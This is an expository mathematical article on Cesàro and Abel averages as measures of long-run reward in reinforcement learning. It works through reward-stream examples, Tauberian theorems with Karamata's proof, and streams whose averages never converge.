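# Cesàro and Abel averages as definitions of long-run reward

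## What are Cesàro and Abel averages?

Cesàro and Abel averages are two ways to assign a single number to an infinite sequence. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed them to give values to series that have no ordinary sum. In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards), they measure how well an agent does over an endless future. The Cesàro average is the limit of the mean of the first n rewards as n grows without bound. The Abel average gives early rewards more weight than late ones, then takes the limit as the difference in weight shrinks to zero.

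### Endless tasks and their totals

A reward stream is an infinite sequence of real numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, ..., one for each time step. Unless stated otherwise, streams are bounded, meaning that the absolute value of every reward is at most some fixed number.

Suppose a delivery robot's battery lasts for one trip. It earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, then 0 for the next step, which it spends charging. Repeated forever, this gives the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, .... A second robot's battery lasts for two trips, so its stream is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, .... The second robot is better, but total reward doesn't show this because both totals are infinite. A series has a finite sum only if its terms shrink to zero, and the rewards in an endless task usually don't. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that total reward is unbounded in tasks that never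 end, and that the popular remedy is to discount future rewards.

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The first robot's MDP has two states, charged and flat. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state ("deliver when charged, charge when flat") and history-dependent if it can depend on the whole past.

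A policy and a starting state determine an expected reward for every step, and these expectations form a reward stream. Questions about the policy's long-run worth are therefore questions about a sequence of numbers. Even a tiny model can produce very odd sequences. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, describe an MDP with a single state and two actions, one costing 1 and the other 0. (They work with costs, but the arithmetic is the same.) A policy that picks the costly action with probability uₙ at step n has expected cost uₙ at that step, and the uₙ can be any numbers between 0 and 1.

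Taking expectations first hides any variation in the average reward between runs. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides whether the agent earns 1 forever or 0 forever. The expected rewards are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ..., and their average is 1/2, though every run averages either 1 or 0.

### Three questions about a stream

Three properties of a reward stream are easy to confuse: the rewards may approach a limit, their averages may approach a limit, and the rewards may add up to a finite sum. A few example streams show how these properties differ.

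| Stream | Limit of the rewards | Limit of the averages | Sum of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | none | 1/2 | infinite |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | none | 0 | none (the running total alternates between 1 and 0) |

If a stream of rewards has a finite sum, the rewards approach 0, and if rewards approach a limit, their averages approach the same limit, though neither converse holds. Every stream with a finite total therefore has a long-run average of 0. This may seem harsh, since a reward of a million followed by zeros ranks equal to a stream of zeros.

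### The two definitions

The Cesàro mean of a stream after n steps is

Cₙ = (r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ)/n.

If these means approach a limit as n grows, that limit is the long-run average of the stream. Adamczyk and colleagues call the same quantity the reward rate of a policy, with the expectation taken over the policy's possible trajectories.

For the Abel mean one first picks a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The discounted value of the stream is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + .... With bounded rewards this sum is always finite: if no reward is larger in size than B, the sum is at most B/(1−γ) in size. But it blows up as γ approaches 1. A constant reward of 1 has a discounted value of 10 when γ is 0.9 and of 100 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by 1−γ cures this, and the result is the Abel mean:

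A(γ) = (1−γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...).

The weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ², ... add up to 1, so A(γ) is a weighted average, and a constant stream of 1s has the value 1 at every γ. At any fixed γ, multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ does not change how streams rank, because the factor is the same for all of them. If A(γ) approaches a limit as γ rises to 1, that limit is the Abel limit.

Both means are the expected reward at a randomly chosen step. For Cₙ, every step from 1 to n is equally likely. For A(γ), the chosen step is the one where a process stops if it has probability 1−γ of stopping after each step. On average, that is step number 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, and Adamczyk and colleagues treat it as the timescale beyond which a discounting agent fails to optimise. Earlier steps carry more weight,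 so when γ is 0.99, about 63% of the weight falls within the first 100 steps and half falls within the first 69. In this report, the effective horizon is instead the number of steps that uses up about half of the remaining weight, which is 69 when γ is 0.99. Making n larger, or moving γ closer to 1, spreads the weight over a longer stretch of the future.

### Two streams worked through

For the one-trip robot, with stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the Cesàro means begin

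1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, 1/2, ....

After an even number of steps, exactly half of the rewards are 1s, so Cₙ = 1/2. After an odd number, there is one more 1 than there are 0s, so Cₙ = 1/2 + 1/(2n). The term 1/(2n) tends to 0 as n grows, so the long-run average is 1/2, even though the rewards keep alternating between 1 and 0.

The Abel mean keeps only the even powers of γ, which form a geometric series:

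A(γ) = (1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ...) = (1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 1/(1+γ).

This is about 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. If the robot had started with a flat battery, the stream would have been 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and its Abel mean would have been γ/(1+γ), which is below 1/2 at every γ but has the same limit. So an agent that discounts prefers the first stream, but the difference, (1−γ)/(1+γ), vanishes as γ approaches 1.

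The two-trip robot's stream, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ..., has Cesàro means 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/3, 5/7, .... After every complete cycle of three steps the mean is exactly 2/3. One step into a new cycle it is 2/3 + 1/(3n), and two steps in it is 2/3 + 2/(3n). The limit is 2/3. For the Abel mean, each cycle contributes 1 + γ and successive cycles shrink by a factor γ³, so

A(γ) = (1−γ)(1+γ)/(1−γ³) = (1+γ)/(1+γ+γ²),

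which also tends to 2/3. The better robot now comes out ahead, 2/3 against 1/2. (With discounting it is ahead at every γ above 0, so here the two ways of scoring never conflict.) Any repeating stream behaves like this, with both limits equal to the mean over one period.

The agreement extends beyond repeating streams. If either limit exists for a bounded stream, the other also exists and has the same value. The harder half of this result is the Hardy–Littlewood theorem.

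### The series 1 − 1 + 1 − ...

Textbooks usually introduce both methods as ways of summing a series, which causes some confusion. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... has no ordinary sum, because its partial sums (the running totals after one term, two terms and so on) are 1, 0, 1, 0, .... These partial sums are the same sequence as the one-trip robot's reward stream. The Cesàro sum of a series is the long-run average of its partial sums, which is 1/2 here.

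Abel's method seems at first to work on something else, since it multiplies the terms of the series, and not the partial sums, by powers of γ. The two come to the same thing. Write a₁, a₂, a₃, ... for the terms and let the rewards rₖ be the partial sums a₁ + ... + aₖ. Then

a₁ + γa₂ + γ²a₃ + ... = (1−γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...).

Weisstein's *Abel-Regularized Sum* gives this identity. It holds because multiplying out the right-hand side makes the coefficient of each power of γ the change from one reward to the next. For 1 − 1 + 1 − ... the left-hand side is 1 − γ + γ² − ... = 1/(1+γ), the same expression as before.

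The value 1/2 is the long-run average of the series' running total, so it is a mistake to read the terms of the series as rewards. An agent that receives rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, ... has a long-run average reward of 0.

The name "Abel summation" has a second meaning as well. It also refers to summation by parts, an algebraic identity for rewriting a finite sum of products:

a₁b₁ + ... + aₙbₙ = r₁(b₁−b₂) + ... + rₙ(bₙ−bₙ₊₁) + rₙbₙ₊₁,

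where rₖ is again a₁ + ... + aₖ. This assigns no value to anything divergent. It is a useful tool all the same: setting bₖ = γᵏ⁻¹ and letting n grow proves the identity between terms and partial sums, because the leftover piece rₙγⁿ goes to 0 when the rₖ are bounded.

*On the Definition of the Sum of a Divergent Series* (Silverman, 1913) retells an old objection to the value 1/2. The fraction (1+x)/(1+x+x²) expands into 1 − x² + x³ − x⁵ + x⁶ − .... At x = 1 this looks like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., but the fraction equals 2/3. Lagrange answered that the expansion skips some powers of x, so the series should be written as 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + .... Its partial sums are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ..., which is the two-trip robot's reward stream. Each zero added to the series repeats the current reward for one more step, and adding infinitely many zeros can change the average.

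### Where the methods came from

The value 1/2 is older than either method. Tucciarone recounts in *Development of the Theory of Summable Divergent Series from 1880 to 1925* that Guido Grandi obtained it in 1703 by setting x = 1 in the expansion of 1/(1+x), and that Leibniz defended it because the partial sums are 1 and 0 equally often. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel proved that if a series converges, its power series approaches the ordinary sum as x rises to 1. Abel thought it shameful to base a proof on a divergent series, but Poisson turned the theorem into a way of summing such series. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Abel summation method* entry, the procedure already appears in the work of Euler and Leibniz. Georg Frobenius connected the two methods in *Ueber die Leibnitzsche Reihe* (1880), proving that whenever the means of the partial sums converge, the power series approaches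 the same value. In 1890 Ernesto Cesàro, who was studying how to multiply series, made averaging an explicit definition of a sum.

### Why these count as reasonable averages

Silverman listed requirements for any generalised sum and checked that arithmetic means satisfy them. The requirements below are his, adapted to reward streams and extended to Abel means.

If the rewards approach a limit L, both averages approach L too. For any given distance, however small, there is a step q from which all the rewards lie within that distance of L. The rewards before step q may be far from L, but they carry less than q/n of the weight in Cₙ, and that share shrinks to zero as n grows. In A(γ), the first q rewards carry a share 1−γ^q of the weight, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In both averages, almost all the weight therefore ends up on rewards within the given distance of L.

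Both averages are also linear. If one stream has long-run average a and another has b, their step-by-step sum has average a + b, and tripling every reward in a stream triples its average. This applies only to streams that have an average.

Neither limit depends on the first few rewards, however many of them we drop, as long as the number is finite. Dropping the first reward changes the sum in Cₙ by a bounded amount, and after division by n that change goes to 0 as n grows. For the Abel mean, A(γ) = (1−γ)r₁ + γA′(γ), where A′(γ) is the Abel mean of the stream without its first reward, so the difference between A and A′ goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Repeating this step removes any finite number of rewards.

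Only the limits are independent of a stream's opening rewards. Consider a stream of a million 0s followed by 1s forever. Its long-run average and its Abel limit are both 1, but its Abel mean is γ to the power of a million, which is practically zero for γ = 0.99 and only about 0.37 for γ = 0.999999. The opening can therefore matter a great deal to an agent with a fixed discount factor.

### Lower and upper limits

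Some bounded reward streams have averages that never converge, for instance when good and bad stretches alternate and each is many times longer than everything before it. Because these averages have no limit, we need the liminf and limsup, the lower and upper limits of a sequence, to describe their long-run behavior.

The sequence −2, 3/2, −4/3, 5/4, −6/5, 7/6, ... has no limit, because it keeps jumping between values near −1 and values near 1. As terms are deleted from the front, the greatest lower bound of the remaining terms rises from −2 to −4/3 to −6/5 and so on, approaching −1. This limit is the liminf. The least upper bound falls from 3/2 to 5/4 to 7/6 and so on, approaching 1, which is the limsup. For any bounded sequence, deleting terms never lowers the greatest lower bound or raises the least upper bound, so both limits exist. The sequence converges exactly when they are equal.

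The lower average of a reward stream is the liminf of its Cesàro means, and the upper average is their limsup. Because these limits are taken over the means rather than the rewards, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has lower and upper averages of 1/2, even though its rewards have liminf 0 and limsup 1. Bishop and colleagues define lower and upper Abel limits in the same way, but let γ approach 1 instead of letting n grow.

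Lower limits always exist, but they are not linear. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... each have liminf 0, but their sum is 1, 1, 1, ..., whose liminf is 1. Lower averages can also fail to be linear when the Cesàro means do not converge.

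## When do the two averages agree?

For both delivery robots the long-run average and the Abel limit came out equal, though the two calculations had little in common. The reason is that every Abel mean is itself an average of Cesàro means. From this it follows quickly that the Abel limit exists whenever the long-run average does. The converse is harder to prove, and it fails without some condition on the rewards. All of this concerns one fixed stream. (An agent with choices may follow a different stream for each n or γ, so the best achievable values need theorems of their own.)

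### Abel means as mixtures of Cesàro means

Let Sₙ = r₁ + ... + rₙ be the total after n steps, so that Sₙ = nCₙ. The identity between the terms of a series and its partial sums applies here too, with the rewards as the terms and the totals Sₙ as the partial sums:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ... = (1−γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + ...).

Now multiply both sides by 1−γ and replace each Sₙ by nCₙ:

A(γ) = (1−γ)²(C₁ + 2γC₂ + 3γ²C₃ + ...).

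The weight on Cₙ is (1−γ)²nγⁿ⁻¹. These weights are positive, and they add up to 1 because differentiating 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ) gives 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + ... = 1/(1−γ)². So A(γ) is a weighted average of C₁, C₂, C₃, ..., and it can't lie above all of them or below all of them.

We can check this with the one-trip robot, whose Cesàro means are 1/2 for even n and 1/2 + 1/(2n) for odd n. The constant 1/2 contributes 1/2 to the weighted average. The factor n in the weights cancels the n in 1/(2n), so the extra terms contribute (1−γ)²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ...)/2 = (1−γ)/(2(1+γ)). The two contributions add up to 1/(1+γ), as before.

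We can also see the identity without algebra by drawing the discount weights as a row of bars, each a little shorter than the one before, and cutting the picture into horizontal slabs. Each slab covers the first n steps evenly, for some n, so it contributes a multiple of Cₙ. The slab that ends at step n is n steps long and as thick as the drop from bar n to bar n+1, which is (1−γ)²γⁿ⁻¹. The picture works for any weights that never increase from one step to the next. Khlopin (2015), in *On asymptotic value for dynamic games with saddle point*, notes the corresponding fact for non-increasing probability densities in continuous time.

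### From Cesàro to Abel

Frobenius's theorem now takes only a few lines, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Comparing Summability Methods* (2024) proves it in much the same way. Suppose the Cesàro means converge to L. Given a small ε, there is an N such that every Cₙ with n > N lies within ε of L. The means C₁, ..., C_N may be far from L, but together their weight in A(γ) is at most

(1−γ)²(1 + 2 + ... + N) = (1−γ)²N(N+1)/2,

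and this goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. With N = 100 and γ = 0.999 it is already down to about half a percent. Almost all of the weight therefore ends up on means within ε of L. Since ε was arbitrary, A(γ) approaches L. Nothing in the argument requires the rewards to be bounded.

The same reasoning works when the Cesàro means do not converge. For any ε, all but finitely many of them are at least the lower average minus ε. The exceptions lose their weight as γ approaches 1, so the lower Abel limit is at least the lower average minus ε, for every ε. Changing the sign of every reward gives the matching bound from above. Hence

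lower average ≤ lower Abel limit ≤ upper Abel limit ≤ upper average.

*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2009) uses this chain to compare an agent's discounted and average payoffs. If a stream's Cesàro means keep moving between 0.4 and 0.6, its Abel means eventually stay within any given small error of that range. The Abel means may vary less than the Cesàro means, because the outer inequalities are strict for some bounded streams.

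### From Abel back to Cesàro

By Frobenius's theorem, Abel averaging is at least as strong as Cesàro averaging, meaning that it gives a value to every stream that has a long-run average and possibly to others. A theorem that infers convergence under a weaker method from convergence under a stronger one needs a side condition. Mathematicians call such results Tauberian theorems, after Alfred Tauber, who proved the first one in 1897. The condition is needed here because A(γ) is a weighted average of many Cesàro means. If those means oscillate, the oscillations might cancel in the weighted average, and then A(γ) would converge while Cₙ did not.

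By the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, if the rewards are bounded below or bounded above and the Abel means converge to L, then the Cesàro means also converge to L. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hardy–Littlewood theorem* entry gives the 1914 form, which concerns power series with non-negative coefficients. If such a series grows like 1/(1−x) as x rises to 1, then the sum of its first n coefficients grows like n. This is the case L = 1, with the rewards as coefficients.

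One consequence, as Bishop and colleagues point out, is that for a stream bounded on one side, either all four quantities in the chain are equal or the two Abel limits differ. So if the Abel means converge, the Cesàro means do too.

The condition also covers some unbounded streams. Let the reward be k at step k² and 0 at every other step, which gives the stream 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, .... The rewards have no upper bound, but none is negative. After k² steps the total is k(k+1)/2, so the long-run average is 1/2.

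### Karamata's proof

Hardy and Littlewood's proof was long. In 1930 Jovan Karamata gave a two-page proof in *Über die Hardy-Littlewoodsche Umkehrung des Abelschen Stetigkeitssatzes*. The version below follows Bell's *Tauber's theorem and Karamata's proof of the Hardy-Littlewood tauberian theorem* (2017).

We may assume that no reward is negative. If the rewards are at least −H, we can add H to each. This raises every Cesàro mean and every Abel mean by H, so it doesn't affect convergence. If the rewards are bounded above, we can change all their signs first.

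The Cesàro weights are level up to some step N and then drop to zero, whereas the Abel weights decay smoothly. Karamata's idea is to build the level shape out of decaying ones. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, define

T(f) = (1−γ)(r₁γf(γ) + r₂γ²f(γ²) + r₃γ³f(γ³) + ...).

If f is the constant 1, then T(f) = γA(γ), which tends to L. If f(t) = tᵏ, the sum in brackets is the same one with γᵏ⁺¹ in place of γ. As γ approaches 1, so does γᵏ⁺¹, which means that the sum multiplied by 1−γᵏ⁺¹ also tends to L. But T(f) has the factor 1−γ instead, and (1−γ)/(1−γᵏ⁺¹) tends to 1/(k+1). So T(tᵏ) tends to L/(k+1), which is L times the area under tᵏ between 0 and 1. Adding up powers of t gives the same rule for every polynomial:

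T(f) tends to L times the area under f.

Next comes the function that produces the level weights. Let g(t) be 1/t when t is at least 1/e, and 0 when t is smaller. Take γ = e^(−1/N). Then γⁿ is at least 1/e exactly when n ≤ N, so γⁿg(γⁿ) equals 1 for the first N steps and 0 afterwards. This gives

T(g) = (1−γ)(r₁ + ... + r_N) = N(1−e^(−1/N))C_N,

and the factor N(1−e^(−1/N)) tends to 1 as N grows. The area under g is the integral of 1/t from 1/e to 1, which is 1. If the area rule holds for g, then C_N tends to L and the theorem is proved.

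Unfortunately g jumps at 1/e, so it is not a polynomial, nor even close to one everywhere. It is enough, though, to trap it between two. For any ε there are polynomials p and P with p ≤ g ≤ P on the whole interval, whose areas are within ε of 1. Bell finds them by replacing the jump with a steep sloping line, once just above g and once just below, and then applying Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as we like. Because no reward is negative, multiplying p ≤ g ≤ P by the rewards keeps the order, and so

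T(p) ≤ T(g) ≤ T(P).

The outer two terms tend to limits within εL of L. Since ε can be as small as we like, T(g) tends to L.

The step from p ≤ g ≤ P to T(p) ≤ T(g) ≤ T(P) uses the bound on the rewards, because a negative reward would reverse the inequality in its own term. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this if the rewards are bounded below; otherwise, no constant is large enough.

Karamata's argument also relies on the weights being exponential, because it uses the fact that the product of two powers of γⁿ is another power of γⁿ. *A tauberian theorem for the conformal bootstrap* (2017), a physics paper, requires a similar theorem for a different family of weights, so the argument does not carry over directly.

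### The stream 1, −2, 3, −4, ...

When the rewards have no bound on either side, the converse can fail. Let rₙ be n for odd n and −n for even n. Differentiating 1 − γ + γ² − ... = 1/(1+γ) and changing signs gives 1 − 2γ + 3γ² − ... = 1/(1+γ)², so the Abel mean is

A(γ) = (1−γ)/(1+γ)².

This is about 0.028 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 0. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ..., and dividing by n gives the Cesàro means

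1, −1/2, 2/3, −1/2, 3/5, −1/2, 4/7, −1/2, ....

For the rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the mean of the first n rewards is −1/2 when n is even and 1/2 + 1/(2n) when n is odd. The lower and upper Cesàro averages are therefore −1/2 and 1/2, while both Abel limits are 0.

The cause is the sharp cutoff in Cₙ. The last reward before the cutoff has weight 1/n and size n, so including it moves the mean by about 1, however large n is. Abel weights have no cutoff, and each reward has almost the same weight as its neighbours. Because neighbouring rewards have opposite signs, most of the sum cancels.

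A stream can have a long-run average only if its rewards grow more slowly than n, which rules one out here. To see why, divide rₙ = nCₙ − (n−1)Cₙ₋₁ by n to get rₙ/n = Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁ + Cₙ₋₁/n, which goes to 0 if the Cesàro means converge. The two methods agree on every bounded stream, but they can also agree on an unbounded one. For example, both give the value 0 to the stream 1, −√2, √3, −√4, ..., which is unbounded in both directions.

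Readers may know 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... as a series with the value 1/4. Enyeart, in *Regularization of Divergent Series and Tauberian Theorems*, uses it to show that Abel's method is strictly stronger than Cesàro's. The stream averaged there is the series' running total, 1, −1, 2, −2, .... Its Abel mean is 1/(1+γ)², which tends to 1/4 as γ → 1, while its Cesàro means alternate between 0 and values near 1/2. This stream differs from the previous example, but it too has an Abel limit and no Cesàro limit.

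The boundedness condition is easy to drop by accident. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) gives a version of the four-term chain that uses only the Cesàro means after every k-th step, for any fixed k. This version holds for bounded rewards, because the means hardly change within k steps once n is large. The paper states it for all real streams, but the stream 1, −2, 3, −4, ... is a counterexample with k = 2. Its means after even numbers of steps are all −1/2, so the chain would force the Abel limit to be −1/2, but the limit is 0.

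### What this means for bounded rewards

For a bounded stream, Frobenius's theorem and the Hardy–Littlewood theorem together show that the Abel limit exists exactly when the long-run average does, and that the two are equal. Switching to Abel averaging therefore does not give a limit for a bounded stream whose Cesàro means never converge. Littlewood, who strengthened Tauber's theorem in 1911, described this kind of failure more generally, noting that a summation method can fail on a series because the series diverges too badly or because it is "too nearly convergent".

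If the Cesàro means C₁, C₂, C₃, ... do not converge, we can also average them, taking Dₙ = (C₁ + ... + Cₙ)/n, and repeat as often as desired. Enyeart calls the results Hölder means. For 1, −2, 3, −4, ..., one extra averaging is enough, because the Cesàro means alternate between −1/2 and values near 1/2, so their average tends to 0. More generally, a lemma in *Some Tauberian Theorems* shows that if a stream has an Abel limit and the sequence left after some number of averagings is bounded on one side, one more averaging makes it converge to the Abel limit.

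For bounded streams, averaging again never helps. Suppose that every reward is at most B in size. The change from one Cesàro mean to the next is

Cₙ₊₁ − Cₙ = (rₙ₊₁ − Cₙ)/(n+1),

which is at most 2B/(n+1) in size. The means therefore move more and more slowly. Now suppose that Dₙ tends to L, but that Cₙ rises above L + 2δ again and again, for some fixed δ > 0. Each time it does, it must stay above L + δ for at least the next hn steps or so, where h = δ/(2B). A stretch of that length makes up a share h/(1+h) of all the steps so far, so by the end of it Dₙ has risen to at least about L + δh/(1+h). This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that Dₙ tends to L. The same argument excludes repeated dips below L − 2δ, so Cₙ itself tends to L. And since the Cesàro means form a bounded sequence of their own, the argument also applies to a third round of averaging, a fourth and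 so on. Enyeart proves a more general theorem of this type, which limits only how fast the sequence can fall.

### Does a discount factor correspond to a horizon?

The weights on the Cesàro means peak near n = 1/(1−γ), which is one reason to treat 1/(1−γ) steps as the horizon for a discount factor γ. The weight on Cₙ₊₁ is γ(n+1)/n times the weight on Cₙ. This ratio is above 1 when n is less than γ/(1−γ) and below 1 when n is greater. At γ = 0.99, C₉₉ and C₁₀₀ tie for the largest weight.

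However, the peak is low, and C₁₀₀ has only about 0.37% of the weight. Half the weight is on means over 167 steps or fewer, and the middle 90% is on means from about n = 35 to n = 472. If the Cesàro means hardly change over that range, A(0.99) will be close to C₁₀₀. For the two-trip robot, both are 0.670 to three decimal places.

For other streams the match can be poor, because Cₙ weights the first n rewards equally while A(γ) gives each later reward less weight. If the first 100 rewards are 0 and the rest are 1, then C₁₀₀ = 0 but A(0.99) = 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. That is the largest gap possible between the two when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Changing n reduces the largest possible gap only a little. The best choice is about 170, and even there the gap can reach 0.28. This happens when the rewards are 1 for 53 steps, 0 up to step 170 and 1 from then on, which makes A(0.99) about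 0.59 and C₁₇₀ about 0.31.

If a stream has a long-run average, the exact number of steps n used for the Cesàro mean stops mattering as γ approaches 1. Half or ten times 1/(1−γ) steps would work equally well, since all the Cesàro means far enough along are close to the same number. Khlopin (2018), in *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, likewise interprets the existence of a limit for the values of games to mean that the exact discount or horizon stops mattering once the discounting is slight enough or the horizon long enough. If the Cesàro means never converge, the choice of n continues to matter however close γ is to 1, and there is no special reason to choose 1/(1−γ).

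## What happens when the averages never settle?

When a bounded stream's Cesàro means have no limit, its Abel means have none either, but the two can swing by very different amounts. In the doubling-block stream, for example, the reward is 1 at steps 4^k to 2·4^k − 1, for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., and 0 at every other step. The 1s come at step 1, steps 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127 and so on. Each block of 1s lasts until the step number doubles, and the 0s after it last until the step number doubles again.

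### Counting the Cesàro means

Block k contains 4^k rewards of 1, so the total at the end of that block is

1 + 4 + ... + 4^k = (4^(k+1) − 1)/3.

The total then stays the same until the next block starts at step 4^(k+1). Just before that, after 4^(k+1) − 1 steps (3, 15, 63, 255 and so on), the Cesàro mean is exactly 1/3. At the end of the block, after only 2·4^k − 1 steps, the same total gives a higher mean, which is 1, 5/7, 21/31, 85/127, ... for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and tends to 2/3. The mean rises during each block and falls between blocks, so the lower average is 1/3 and the upper average is 2/3.

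The means also come arbitrarily close to every number between 1/3 and 2/3 infinitely often, because they keep moving back and forth between those two values in steps that shrink to zero. So the Cesàro means alone give no reason to prefer 1/2 to 0.4 as the long-run reward.

The averages keep swinging because each block's length is roughly a fixed fraction of the total length before it. Growing blocks don't always have this effect. *Summability of alternating gap series* (Keating and Reade, 2000) compares the doubling pattern with one based on squares, which as a reward stream is one 1, three 0s, five 1s, seven 0s and so on. After k² steps, the next block is 2k + 1 steps long, a share of the total that shrinks to zero as k grows, and the long-run average is 1/2.

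### The Abel means of the same stream

In the Abel mean, block k contributes γ^(4^k − 1) − γ^(2·4^k − 1), because the sum over a block is a finite geometric series. Write γ = e^(−s), so that s goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 and 1/s is close to 1/(1−γ). Then A(γ) = e^s F(s), where

F(s) = (e^(−s) − e^(−2s)) + (e^(−4s) − e^(−8s)) + (e^(−16s) − e^(−32s)) + ....

Counting from k = 0, the k-th bracket is e^(−s·4^k) − e^(−2s·4^k). The factor e^s tends to 1, so only F matters in the limit.

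Replacing s by 4s turns each bracket into the next one, so F(4s) is F(s) without its first bracket, and that bracket is smaller than s. When s is tiny, F therefore takes almost the same value at s, s/4, s/16 and so on. These points are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so F almost repeats at regular intervals on that scale, and its oscillation doesn't shrink to zero as s does.

All the terms in F(s) + F(2s) cancel except e^(−s), which tends to 1 as s tends to 0. So 1/2 is the only possible limit of the Abel means. When s is small and F(s) is a little above 1/2, F(2s) is below 1/2 by nearly the same amount.

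The table compares the two means over one full cycle, with n set equal to 1/(1−γ).

| n, or 1/(1−γ) | Cesàro mean Cₙ | Abel mean A(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.6667 | 0.4998 |
| 46,341 | 0.4714 | 0.5027 |
| 65,536 | 0.3333 | 0.5002 |
| 92,682 | 0.5286 | 0.4973 |
| 131,072 | 0.6667 | 0.4998 |

The Abel means oscillate between about 0.497 and 0.503, which is easy to mistake for convergence. Someone who computed the discounted value at a dozen discount factors close to 1 and rounded to two decimals would get 0.50 every time.

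The web page *Solution to puzzle 141* gives an elementary proof that F has no limit. It tabulates F at γ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The values start at 0.309 and are still below 1/2 at γ = 2047/2048, but reach 0.500078 at γ = 4095/4096. F(s/4) equals F(s) plus one positive bracket, so F is larger at s/4, larger again at s/16, and so on. F therefore stays above 0.500078 along this sequence, so it can't tend to 1/2, and no other limit is possible.

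G. H. Hardy had already proved in 1907 that the limit doesn't exist. Keating and Reade worked out the size of the swing with the Poisson summation formula, which turns a sum over integers into a sum over frequencies. The main frequency has amplitude

2/√(ln 2 · sinh(π²/ln 2)) ≈ 0.00275,

and all the others together add about a billionth at most. Plotted against the logarithm of s, the Abel mean is very nearly a perfect cosine wave around 1/2.

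The swing is this small because each Abel mean spreads most of its weight over Cesàro means across a more than thirteenfold range of n. The stream completes a cycle each time n quadruples, so this range covers nearly two cycles, and most of the highs and lows cancel. Less cancels when the cycles are longer. For example, if each stretch lasts until the step number has grown tenfold (1s at steps 1 to 9, 0s at steps 10 to 99 and so on), the Cesàro means swing between 1/11 and 10/11, and the Abel means between about 0.28 and 0.72.

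### Which patterns are possible?

When a bounded stream's lower and upper Abel limits differ, its lower average may equal the lower Abel limit or lie below it, and its upper average may equal the upper Abel limit or lie above it. That gives four patterns. Mathematicians since Hardy had given examples in which both averages differ from their Abel limits, and the doubling-block stream is one. Bishop and colleagues found bounded streams for the other three patterns.

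| Stream | Lower average | Lower Abel limit | Upper Abel limit | Upper average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling blocks | 1/3 | about 0.497 | about 0.503 | 2/3 |
| Stretches of 1!, 2!, 3!, ... steps, alternately 0s and 1s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0s from step k! to step 2k! − 1, otherwise 1s | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| The previous stream with 0s and 1s exchanged | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The second stream begins with one 0, two 1s, six 0s, twenty-four 1s and a hundred and twenty 0s, so its stretches end at steps 1, 3, 9, 33, 153 and so on, which are sums of factorials. Each stretch is longer than everything before it combined, and the ratio grows without limit. The Cesàro mean is therefore near 1 at the end of a long stretch of 1s and near 0 at the end of the next stretch. It gets close to these values slowly. After the 720 1s that end at step 873, the mean is 0.85, and the 5,040 0s that follow bring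 it down to 0.13.

Abel means don't remove this swing. Suppose a stretch of constant reward runs from step L to step M, with M much larger than L. We can choose γ so that 1/(1−γ) is much larger than L but much smaller than M. The share of the weight before the stretch is then about 1 − γ^L, and the share after it is about γ^M. Both are tiny, so nearly all the weight is inside the stretch, and the Abel mean is near 0 or near 1, depending on which stretch we chose.

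In the third stream, each stretch of 0s runs from a step k! to about step 2·k!, while the stretches of 1s grow longer relative to what came before. Just before step k!, the earlier 0s are a negligible share of the steps, so the Cesàro mean is near 1. When the stretch of 0s ends, 0s make up about half of all steps so far, so the mean has dropped to about 1/2.

The lower Abel limit is 3/4, not 1/2, because an Abel mean can give a block of 0s at most a quarter of the weight. The 0s that start at step k! get a share close to γ^(k!) − γ^(2k!). With x = γ^(k!), this is x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At that γ, half of the weight falls before the 0s, a quarter falls on them, and the last quarter falls on the steps after them, which are nearly all 1s. A Cesàro mean can give the 0s half the weight because it can stop exactly where they end, whereas an Abel mean has no cutoff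 and also gives weight to later steps.

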